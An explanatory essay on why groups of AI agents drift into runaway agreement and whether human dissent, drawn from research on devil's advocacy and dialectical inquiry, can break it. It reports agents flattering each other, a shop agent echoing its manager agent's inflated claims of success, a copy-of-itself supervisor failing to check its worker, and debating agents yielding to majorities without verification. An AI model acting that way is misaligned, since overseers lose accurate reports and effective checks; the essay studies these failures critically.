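# Human dissent as a remedy for runaway agreement among AI agents

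## How groups of AI agents come to agree too much

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools and messages to work towards a goal over many steps. Companies and researchers now often run several agents together. For example, one agent writes code and another reviews it, a manager agent sets targets for a worker agent, or five agents answer the same medical question and compare their reasoning. They hope that, as on a committee, one member will catch what another misses. Often, though, the agents end up agreeing without any of them having checked anything.

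Runaway agreement is agreement that grows because the parties keep endorsing one another, not because of new evidence. It can end in a false consensus, a shared answer that is wrong. Agents also sometimes settle on a correct answer for no good reason, or talk themselves into a state where there is no answer to be right or wrong about. A person can interrupt with an objection, a question or a fact. Since people use agents largely to save human time, the practical problem is how little interruption is enough and what it should consist of.

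AI agents come to agree too much in two kinds of situation, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. In open-ended conversation, agents drift towards a shared mood or a repeated pattern. On a question that has a right answer, they agree too early and stop looking.

### Drift in open-ended talk

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vivid case of drift at a small vending business in the company's lunchroom. Anthropic had set up an agent named Claudius to run the shop for its staff. Claudius lost money at first, so the company gave it a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and received reports over a Slack channel. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night.

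In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and listed the achievements of the past 12 hours and 47 minutes, which were a rise from $0 to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". At its largest, the business had machines in three cities on two continents. Claudius answered "PERFECT!", repeated the announcement, called it the absolute pinnacle of achievement and turned the boast into a list of completion metrics. The reply added praise but no new facts about the shop, and it gave Cash more to build on in the next message.

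Anthropic says it ended these conversations with "more aggressive prompting", meaning firmer instructions to the agents. People therefore stopped the drift from outside the conversation, without arguing with either agent. The project also switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to the newer Sonnet 4.5, so it is hard to say how much the instructions helped. Cash and Claudius were copies of the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks helps explain why Cash was a poor supervisor.

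The overnight messages resembled conversations Anthropic had described in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic had connected two copies of the model and given them almost no direction beyond lines such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank space. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript and "eternal" about 54 times. One transcript contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times.

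Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a changing system moves towards from many different starting points and then stays near, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl. Giving Opus 4 a specific task or role weakened the pull, but about 13% of conversations in automated tests still reached the bliss state within 50 turns. Letting the copies end the conversation at any time had a larger effect. They ended it after about seven turns, after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before reaching the bliss state.

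Later Claude models end these conversations differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on a repeat of the exercise with 200 conversations per model. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation on. The endings that replaced it were hardly more useful. Two copies of Sonnet 4.6 ended up trading single emojis in 66% of conversations, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why neither copy could stop talking.

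Models other than Claude also drift. Early in 2026, researchers let pairs of models from several companies talk for 30 turns, using five different open-ended openings, and most of the leading models settled into their own characteristic end state. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted policy-style frameworks and kept refining them. When the opening line asked them to talk about climbing, they ended up repeating the sentence "Grades are local" to each other. xAI's Grok 4.1 went from concrete topics to techno-spiritual word salad, and then kept saying goodbye.

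Some of these runs are directly relevant to remedies. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 nine rules forbidding its usual habits, such as designing frameworks or numbering versions, but by turn 22 it had produced a branching decision procedure anyway. Adding a fixed topic to the rules worked better: three runs stayed on the topic of climbing to the end, though in rather obsessive technical detail. In a mixed pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that the conversation was stuck in a pattern, but Grok agreed at once in the same mystical language, and the two went on to exchange identical symbols.

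### Measuring the pull

Reading transcripts is an imprecise way to decide whether a conversation has settled. Ko and Geiping tried to measure this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026). They ran 20-turn debates between two agents on 20 controversial topics, such as tuition-free college, instructing one agent to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired two different models. A separate program converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for each topic so that the result would reflect a model's way of talking more than the subject. Each debate became a path through a 384-dimensional space, ending at the last reply.

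When models debated copies of themselves, the paths started close together and moved apart, and each model's endpoints gathered in a region that Ko and Geiping call a basin. To test whether the basins were distinct they computed a basin separation score for each model A:

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their centre, B is the model whose endpoints lie nearest to A's, and D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above one as separation.

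That threshold is too low because D(A, B) always includes the internal spread of both groups. The score therefore cannot fall below one, and two equally spread groups that overlap exactly would score two. Their other results are better evidence. Selected debates that they repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions, and the models still separated when both agents had a neutral role instead of opposing ones. A standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.07 when they grouped endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The basins are probably real, but they are broad and overlap a good deal.

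For pairs of different models, Ko and Geiping defined a "partnerward pull" that is 0 if a model ends where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and 1 if it moves all the way to its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and drew its partners towards its own habit of commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, although that figure rests on a single partner, GPT-4o mini. Models paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 also praised their partners more than they did when talking to copies of themselves. Pairing two different models therefore does not guarantee two independent voices, since one may take on the manner of the other.

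Agents can sound alike without agreeing. Ko and Geiping had each agent fill in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they started on, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok held an extreme position throughout, even when its replies had grown similar to its partner's, so a monitor that tracked only tone would misjudge such a debate.

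### Why small tendencies add up

The usual explanation is that each reply slightly amplifies the last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to an image generator that copies a picture, then copies its own copy, and so on for hundreds of rounds. Each change is barely visible, but the changes tend in the same direction, and eventually nothing of the original is left. Two copies of a language model in conversation form the same kind of loop. Suppose the model has a tendency towards warmth and spiritual talk that is too slight to show in an answer about flatworm genetics. Each copy matches the tone of the reply it has just read and adds a little more warmth and spirituality, so the tendency grows with each turn. As an invented example, if each reply were 5% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about four times as effusive as the first, and the hundredth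 more than a hundred times.

Astral Codex Ten offers this as a theory, and the evidence for it is indirect. It explains why the endings vary, since models with different faint leanings should end up in different places. It fits opinions less well. When Ko and Geiping let agents discuss a topic without assigned sides, each model levelled off at its own characteristic position instead of growing steadily more extreme, so any amplification seems to stop at some level.

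The theory also holds that the leaning accumulates only when nothing from outside pulls the conversation back. A test of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the lack of outside input may matter more than a flattering partner. Anthropic reports that when a user repeatedly sent only "hi", with no praise, the model was confused for about seven turns and then began to produce stories, fun facts or newsletters. These escalated for 50 to 100 turns, and its replies eventually shrank to single emojis or "hi"s. If missing input causes the drift, a person would not need to win an argument with the agents to stop it, and any real piece of news might be enough, at least for a while.

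### Early agreement on questions with right answers

The other situation arises most clearly in multi-agent debate, where several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Because the questions have correct answers, researchers can count how often the group is wrong and examine how it reached those wrong answers.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (October 2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates on problems in finance, medicine, coding, ethics and other fields, typically with three, five or seven AI agents. In most of the non-coding tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. From the second round, it saw the others' answers, confidence and explanations before revising its own answer. The debate stopped when all the agents agreed or after at most five rounds, and if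 they still disagreed, a moderator picked the answer. The groups got 3,543 problems wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round.

Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 1,913 of the 3,211, or 59.6%. By this they mean that agents converged too early, or followed the majority, without independently verifying the answer. They divided it further, and one debate can fall under several headings:

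| Form of premature consensus | Failed debates | Share of the 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Social convergence: agents agree because others do, and treat the agreement as evidence | 1,053 | 32.8% |
| Anchor-driven lock-in: an early answer or a dominant advocate fixes the outcome | 571 | 17.8% |
| Premature closure: agents stop although evidence is missing or code is untested | 367 | 11.4% |
| Masked conflict: apparent agreement covers a dispute that nobody resolved | 153 | 4.8% |

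The headline figure needs a comparison, because agents might agree just as hastily when they are right. Pitre and colleagues make two comparisons, with different results. On the six non-coding datasets, premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. But the language model that labelled the failures was told they were failures, while the one that labelled the successes was not told the outcome. In a smaller sample, they paired a correct and an incorrect debate on the same question and hid the outcome from the labeller in every case. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of these 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. This second comparison is fairer, and it suggests that agreeing without checking is common in both correct and incorrect debates and preserves whichever answer is ahead.

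How majorities shifted during debate supports that reading. Groups in which most agents started with a wrong answer stayed wrong about two times in three, while those in which most started with the right answer ended up wrong in fewer than one case in ten. Debate in these experiments therefore mostly failed to correct a bad start, which is what people want it for. Larger groups overrode a correct minority more often, in 17.7% of debates with seven agents compared with 11.4% with three.

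Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw what the others had said. Agents' stated confidence then rose by about 10 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and about 5 points in those that ended with a right one. By the last round, agents reported 89% confidence in the wrong debates and 93% in the right ones, so a person reading only the final answers would have had little basis for telling which were wrong.

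Agreement is not suspicious in itself. When all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, before reading one another's answers, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for debates that ran longer. Easy questions explain part of the gap. The rest may be because matching answers are real evidence when the agents haven't yet seen one another's, while later agreement comes partly from agents repeating one another.

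Open flattery was conspicuous in the lunchroom shop but almost absent here. Pitre and colleagues labelled only one of 3,211 failures as sycophancy. Their agents were open-weight models (models anyone can download), several of them small, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest systems. But an agent can evidently give in to a majority without praising anyone, and instructions against flattery would not prevent that.

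### Groupthink and the remedies people have tried

Human groups have the same weakness, which psychologists call "groupthink." The journalist William H. Whyte coined the term in 1952, and the Yale psychologist Irving Janis made it famous two decades later with a book on foreign-policy disasters, including the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can care so much about agreeing that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. They keep doubts to themselves, treat silence as agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Janis recommended, among other things, that leaders hold back their own opinions, that separate groups work on the same problem, that outside experts attend meetings, and that at least one member play devil's advocate. The theory became popular without much testing, with fewer than two dozen studies examining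 it directly between 1972 and 1998. It also applies only partly to AI agents. The officials Janis studied had friendships and standing to protect, and a language model has nothing so definite at stake, although Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made its shop agents act like a friend who just wants to be nice.

Later researchers turned some of this advice into set procedures. Devil's advocacy assigns someone to criticise the group's proposal without offering an alternative. Dialectical inquiry has the group debate a plan and a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. Dissent is called authentic when the dissenter holds the view they argue for, and contrived when they have been assigned or scripted to disagree.

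People who want to stop runaway agreement among AI agents can draw four lessons from this history. The most convenient is that a group decides better when someone is assigned to attack its plan, whatever that person privately believes. A supervisor could then interrupt a group of agents with scripted objections. A conflicting lesson is that only sincere dissent works, because a group easily discounts an objector who is playing a part. Supervision would then require someone who has looked at the agents' work and really thinks it is wrong, and such people are scarce.

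Others would have the agents themselves dissent, since they can object at any hour and at little cost. But a critic built on the same model as its partner, as Cash was, may not notice what the partner missed. Some think dissent is the wrong tool. They would collect each agent's answer before it has seen the others', then test the result against something outside the conversation, such as a calculation, a document or working code.

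## The case for assigned dissent: devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

The evidence that assigned dissent improves decisions comes from human groups, mostly in research on corporate planning. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies from the first fifty years of this research.

### From a divided company to the laboratory

The case for assigned dissent began with Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). Mason wanted a planning technique that would expose the assumptions behind a proposal, so that managers could reconsider them, and would suggest better ones. He took his method from the philosopher Hegel, by way of the systems theorist C. West Churchman. In Hegel's scheme, a thesis conflicts with its opposite, the antithesis, to produce a synthesis that keeps what was sound in each. Mason made the thesis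 a plan, the antithesis a counter-plan and the synthesis a final plan.

*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Mason tried dialectical inquiry at a company whose top executives had split into two camps. A deadline left no time to test the assumptions behind either camp's strategy. Mason presented both sides himself and showed that each of the ordinary operating figures he used, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives had thought they disagreed about the figures, but they actually disagreed about what to assume. They then wrote a new plan. Their disagreement was genuine, but Mason could bring it into the open without sharing either camp's convictions.

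*A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* restated the idea mathematically, using Bayesian probability (the rules for revising a belief as evidence comes in). Its central principle is that people understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it. *Assumptional Analysis* offered a more systematic way to uncover and challenge assumptions. Ian Mitroff, who became Mason's main collaborator, ran a version of this with James Emshoff. Managers listed the assumptions behind a strategy, negated them, and checked again whether the data could support an opposite strategy. They also rated each assumption for importance and certainty, which helped focus the debate.

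Managers seemed to find this useful, but Mason and Mitroff worked with one company at a time and had no comparison groups. A company that stops to examine its strategy might improve under almost any method. Richard Cosier and Charles Schwenk wanted controlled experiments. They compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy and with the expert approach, in which decision makers simply receive a specialist's plan.

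In a 1978 study, Cosier and his colleagues had 108 business students manage a small imaginary shop through eight rounds of decisions about prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some a plan and a counter-plan, and some a plan and a critique of it, while a control group received no advice. In all three simulated markets, the students with a critique made more profit than those with the expert's plan alone or the two opposing plans. They outearned the control group in two of the three.

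After a related study in 1980, Cosier and Schwenk suggested that a critique might work better than a counter-plan because a reader with a plan and a list of its faults has to go back to the evidence. When given two complete plans, they suggested, readers tend to choose one and accept its assumptions.

Mitroff did not accept that this was a test of dialectical inquiry. He saw the method as a heated debate in which people with a stake in the outcome might invent new alternatives, and a student who reads two documents has nobody to debate with. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, also raised the possibility that the order of the material had influenced the earlier results. To resolve the dispute, researchers needed an experiment in which live groups carried out the procedures.

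### One decision, four procedures

Suppose a company makes dishwashers for hotels and restaurants. Its orders have risen 15% a year for three years, and four managers must decide whether to spend $40 million on a second factory.

Under the expert approach, the planning department studies the question and sends the managers a report that recommends building the factory. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this as the traditional way to make strategic decisions. The managers can question the report, but nobody has the job of finding fault with it, and they approve the project.

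Under the consensus approach, each manager works out a recommendation alone and then explains it to the others. Simko gave his consensus groups written instructions, adapted from earlier experiments, to resist pressure that had no logical basis, to welcome differences of opinion, and to treat any early agreement as suspect until they knew why people had agreed. Members didn't have to be completely satisfied with the outcome, but each had to be able to accept it on logical grounds. In the dishwasher company, one manager wants the full factory, another wants a smaller one, and two want to build it in stages. They settle on building in stages. Nobody asks whether orders will keep rising, because all four assume they will.

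Devil's advocacy starts from a plan and adds a critique. In Cosier and Schwenk's experiments, the critique was a document. In a live group, one half can write the plan and the other half can look for everything wrong with it. The first half then revises the plan until both halves can accept it. In a lighter version, one member plays the critic during an ordinary discussion. Here, the critic points out that most of the growth came from a single hotel chain that was refitting its kitchens, and that the contract ends next year. The critic doesn't have to propose an alternative. The managers postpone the factory until they have enough orders from other customers.

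Dialectical inquiry takes more steps. Simko's instructions, which he modelled on those of Schweiger and his colleagues, went roughly as follows:

1. The group divides into two halves.
2. One half writes a recommendation, together with the assumptions, facts and data that support it.
3. The other half receives the list of assumptions and writes a counter-recommendation from contrary ones.
4. Each half presents its case to the other, aloud and in writing.
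5. The two halves debate until they agree which assumptions have survived, and add any new ones that came up on the way.
6. The whole group writes a final recommendation from the surviving assumptions.

In the dishwasher company, half of the managers recommend building the factory because they assume that orders will keep rising and that the present factory cannot produce any more. The other half assume the opposite on both points and propose a night shift instead of building. Both sides argue from the same sales and production records. They find that the hotel contract accounts for most of the growth, but that a night shift would add less output than its supporters thought. The final plan is to start the night shift, buy an option on some land and review orders in 18 months.

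A critic can discredit a group's plan without offering a replacement. Dialectical inquiry avoids this by making the group build an alternative, but that alternative starts as a reaction to the original plan. Churchman himself warned that the thesis is only one of many possible starting points, and Simko thought that laboratory versions of dialectical inquiry had ignored this. If both halves of the dishwasher company assume that the firm should keep making dishwashers, even a fierce debate between them will not expose that assumption.

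### How live groups did

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups of MBA students. Each group analysed a business case and produced recommendations along with the assumptions behind them. Judges who taught and researched management then rated both. The groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

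Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, asked whether the groups had made good use of their members. Groups using either conflict procedure produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone. Simko adds that these groups also outperformed their best individual member. The consensus groups did not significantly outperform either their average or their best member. Groups often do worse than their most capable member because the others outvote or ignore that person, so outperforming the best member is a stronger result than outperforming consensus groups. Pitre and colleagues also saw majorities in AI debates override an agent that had the right answer.

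Students may behave differently from professional planners, so Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers who did strategic planning, and tracked them as they gained experience with the procedures. Both conflict procedures again led to better decisions than consensus, and the managers who used them reported reconsidering their own assumptions more. The study found no difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, so it did not replicate the advantage that dialectical inquiry had shown in 1986.

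Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (1994). They gave 25 groups a complicated planning task, and the groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry. They also sorted participants by cognitive complexity, roughly a person's ability to see an issue from several sides and relate those sides to one another. Groups of low scorers using devil's advocacy wrote poorer recommendations than the other groups and participated less equally. Perhaps a critique without an alternative is of little use to people who cannot work out what to do with it, but 25 groups split four ways is weak evidence for that.

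AI agents communicate by text, so the most relevant experiments are those in which people did too. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, studied groups that worked face to face and groups that worked over computers. Groups with devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups with dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan. The computer groups also considered more alternatives than the face-to-face groups, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. Text alone does not seem to make people agree too early, but in Pitre and colleagues' debates among AI agents, errors peaked as soon as the agents read one another's answers.

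*Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) compared dialectical inquiry with a constructive form of consensus in groups that met only online, and found no difference in decision quality. Members of the dialectical inquiry groups nevertheless thought they had evaluated the problem in more depth. Participants' sense that a debate was thorough is therefore weak evidence that it improved the decision.

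### Results that don't depend on judges

Most of these experiments measured quality by asking experts to rate written plans that nobody carried out, so we don't know which plans would have worked. A group that has to list and defend its assumptions will probably write a fuller plan, and experts may rate it higher for that reason.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) avoided the problem by using a murder mystery with one right answer. The clues formed a hidden profile, meaning that members could find the culprit only by pooling facts that each of them held alone. Earlier research with the same mystery had found that groups did worse than individuals, because people tended not to mention clues only they had. Waddell and colleagues let some groups discuss the case freely and assigned a devil's advocate in others. *Devil's Advocates* (Roberto, 2012) explains that they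 told this person to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage people to think differently. The groups with an advocate made better decisions.

This is probably the most useful of the experiments for anyone who supervises AI agents. Changing only one person's instructions brought the group closer to a correct answer. But Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the decisive facts are harder to bring out. They also did not observe the advocates at work, so it is unclear whether the advocates' objections helped or their questions simply prompted other members to mention their clues.

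Simko replaced the judges with a business game. Teams ran competing manufacturers and made decisions each quarter, such as price, production and research spending, and a computer calculated their profits. Ninety undergraduates, 32 MBA students and 28 managers formed 40 teams. The undergraduates played twelve simulated quarters over twelve weeks, and the others played four quarters in a day. Teams using dialectical inquiry outperformed those using consensus.

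Simko also tested his own variation, dialectical exchange. Each half of the team wrote a plan and kept a separate list of the assumptions behind it. The halves then swapped plans, and each prepared arguments for the plan it had not written. They debated and revealed the original assumptions only at the end. Everyone therefore argued for an assigned position and against a plan they had helped to write. This method also outperformed consensus, which suggests that dissent does not have to be sincere to help. It performed about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry, and participants reported significantly less conflict.

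This result is the most direct support for the case for procedure, but it comes from the method's inventor, who also went from room to room while the teams worked. The managers, the most interesting group because of their experience, formed only eight teams across four conditions.

Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, had used the same game to compare dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy, consensus and a control condition. The dialectical inquiry teams budgeted more for factories and for research and development than teams in any other condition, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of better long-term planning. But spending more can also be a mistake, so Simko's comparison of profits is stronger evidence.

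### Pooling the studies

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had spent a decade arguing over which procedure was better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to settle the dispute by combining the experiments statistically. A meta-analysis puts results from different studies on a common scale so that a researcher can average them. A typical measure is

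d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores under the two procedures and s is the usual spread of scores within a group. A d of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart, whether the studies measured profit or judges' ratings. Schwenk concluded that neither procedure was superior to the other.

The later experiments give little reason to disagree. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions in 1986, the two procedures did equally well among the managers in 1989, and devil's advocacy produced better assumptions in Stone and colleagues' groups. Fjermestad's review, thirty years after Schwenk's, found that experiments tended to favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in real organisations supported dialectical inquiry. He notes that leaders took part in the case studies but not in the experiments. Another difference is that companies choose dialectical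 inquiry when they already have two camps, as Mason's did, whereas students in a laboratory must invent a disagreement.

Even if the two kinds of assigned dissent perform equally well, we still don't know how much either improves on ordinary discussion, which matters more here. Averaging the results can't answer that question if the studies share the same weaknesses. Many of the early experiments had students read documents alone, and many of the later ones had students analyse one case in a single session and submit their analysis to judges. A hundred such studies would give a precise estimate of how the procedures affect students' case reports, but they wouldn't show how the procedures affect a company's performance.

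Another problem is that small samples hide real effects. *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, reports an experiment with 72 undergraduates in 12 groups of six. It found no significant difference between dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and unstructured consensus in decision quality, conflict or commitment. But each condition had only about four groups. With so few, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two conditions only if their averages were more than two standard deviations apart, which is far more than any procedure is likely to achieve. The result is therefore only very weak evidence that the methods don't differ.

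Broader reviews lean in favour of assigned dissent. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on the methods of American intelligence analysts, reviewed research on 12 formal techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy. It also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. Its experiment with 21 graduate students confirmed two of the review's other findings but did not confirm the one about conflict. People may not use the techniques even where the evidence is favourable, and one in three of the analysts surveyed said they never did.

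Assigned criticism probably helps human groups. It worked better than consensus for both students and managers, and it helped on a puzzle with a known answer. The size of the benefit is much less certain and seems to depend on the task and on who is in the group.

### What it costs

Members of the consensus groups in 1986 enjoyed themselves more than those in the conflict groups, even though they made worse decisions. The conflict groups' lower enjoyment is a drawback for a company, because the people who argue over a plan usually have to carry it out together. The middle managers also accepted their decisions less readily after a conflict procedure. In the murder mystery task, groups with a devil's advocate had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the problem. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive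 criticism.

Chanin and Simko, by contrast, found that students and managers who had used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy in the business game were more satisfied than those who had used consensus. They describe the participants as exhilarated by the debate. They used the same questionnaire as in 1986, so the difference may lie in the game, where teams competed against one another and saw the results of their decisions. People may mind arguing less when it helps them beat another team.

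The middle managers also reached decisions faster, made better ones and reacted more favourably as they gained experience with the procedures. Some of the dissatisfaction in single-session experiments may therefore come from learning an awkward routine. The procedures still take time, however. Stone and colleagues' devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish than their dialectical inquiry groups, which is surprising, since devil's advocacy requires only one plan.

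AI agents that start each task afresh would not carry resentment from one task to the next, so the drawbacks of assigning dissent to them would mainly be the time and computing it takes. A person who had to write each critique would still spend working hours on it.

### Is it the dissent or the structure?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that dissent contributed to them. Dialectical inquiry makes people divide the work, write down their assumptions and go over the decision twice. Any procedure with these steps might help, even if nobody disagreed.

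The consensus groups provide a partial answer, because in Simko's experiments they also had written instructions, which told them to prepare individually and be suspicious of early agreement, and they still did worse. But they had less to do, since they filled in one form for each decision while the dialectical inquiry teams filled in three. Schweiger and Sandberg recognized this problem and called for research into which parts of the debate made the difference.

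Two of the experiments come closer to isolating dissent. Cosier's students all managed the same shop under the same rules, and those who received a critique with the plan did better than those who received only the plan. They didn't debate or divide the work, so neither can explain the gap, but they may have benefited more from the facts in the critique than from the disagreement. In the murder mystery, the groups with an advocate didn't fill in forms or split into halves, but one member had a different role. Roberto says that in his other research, devil's advocates did more good by getting people to explore new options than by "just poking holes in the existing ideas".

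So criticism itself seems to help, though these experiments cannot cleanly separate its effect from that of the extra information and attention that come with it. They also did not compare assigned critics with people who sincerely disagreed. Separating these effects matters less to someone designing a procedure than to a psychologist, because a procedure can assign all three. A supervisor with little time would start with a single critic, since that was enough to improve Waddell and colleagues' groups, and would keep the full debate for decisions that justify writing two plans.

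## The case that only sincere dissent works

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy, which the planning experiments had not done. She presented people with the same objections from a critic who seemed to mean them and from one who was playing a part. She had doubted devil's advocacy for years before testing it, and her results convinced her that playing a part removes the benefit of dissent.

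### What a dissenter does to the listeners

In *How to Make the Best Decisions*, a Spirituality & Health article for general readers, Nemeth argues that the main benefit of dissent is its effect on how other people think. People who face someone who really disagrees with them search for more information, consider more alternatives and think in more original ways. She calls this divergent thinking, and says it happens whether or not the dissenter has a good case. She thinks most people overlook this benefit and tolerate a dissenter only because of the small chance that the dissenter is right.

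The idea grew out of research on how minorities influence majorities. Psychologists had tended to assume that people with status or numbers influence everyone else. *Minority Influence Theory* (Nemeth, 2010) describes how researchers responded by showing that a minority can win people over too. Nemeth became more interested in how a minority affects the people it doesn't win over. In an early experiment, she and a colleague had people hear either a majority or a minority say that something blue was green. Everyone then listed what the words "blue" and "green" brought to mind, and those who had heard the minority listed more. The minority was plainly wrong about the colour, so the accuracy of its opinion can't explain the benefit.

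Juries are a less encouraging example. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. She takes this as a sign of the power of majorities, which she says depends on unanimity, so that even one mistaken challenger frees the others to think. But many of those first ballots must also have had dissenters, who were presumably sincere, and most of them evidently lost. Sincere dissent doesn't often change a jury's verdict, though it may help jurors think.

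Nemeth argues that the majority can't really debate an assigned critic, because people know the critic is acting. They can't tell whether the critic believes what they say, and they can't hope to change the critic's mind. The critic also risks nothing, whereas a person who stands alone against a group and doesn't back down shows a conviction that makes the others wonder what they have missed. She described the challenge to Schlitz as "sort of like a smack on the head".

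Nemeth illustrates the difference between assigned and sincere dissent with the Catholic Church, where the term "devil's advocate" originated. In 1587 the Church began to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. It dropped the role in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that it examined the evidence more carefully because it heard him, but she can't show this. A dissenter might improve people's thinking without changing their decision, so in her experiments she measured the thinking.

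### The same words from two kinds of critic

In 1998 Nemeth and three graduate students seated people in groups of four at a table with partitions between them. Each group discussed a personal injury case by computer and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers knew from a pretest that people would favour a low award, and everyone did start below $150,000.

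The participants thought they were reading one another's messages, but the researchers had written all of them in advance. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two of the others agreed with them. In some groups the remaining member, person B, agreed as well. In other groups B argued for high compensation, either as B's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

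Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of the case or of someone else's comment. They also noted whether the thoughts favoured the participant's own position or considered both sides.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), people who faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly. People who faced an assigned dissenter had more thoughts supporting the position they already held, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers call "cognitive bolstering of the initial viewpoint". They seem to have used the assigned dissenter to practise their rebuttals.

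If this is right, a supervisor who interrupts a group with scripted objections might leave it more attached to its answer than before. But the comparison Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health is between people who faced an assigned critic and people who faced a sincere one. To show that an assigned critic does harm, she would need to show that people bolstered their views more with one than with no critic at all. Her article does not give those figures or the size of any difference.

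One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Perhaps the listeners assumed that B was privately on their side. Nemeth and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice and typed the same prewritten comments every time. In one condition, the others took the comments for an opinion she had offered freely. In three more conditions, they knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and they also knew one of the following:

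- nothing about her real view
- that she really agreed with the majority
- that she really believed what she was arguing

The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality. The kind of devil's advocate a group had faced made no difference on any measure. Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and those solutions were also more creative, by a score that combined number and quality.

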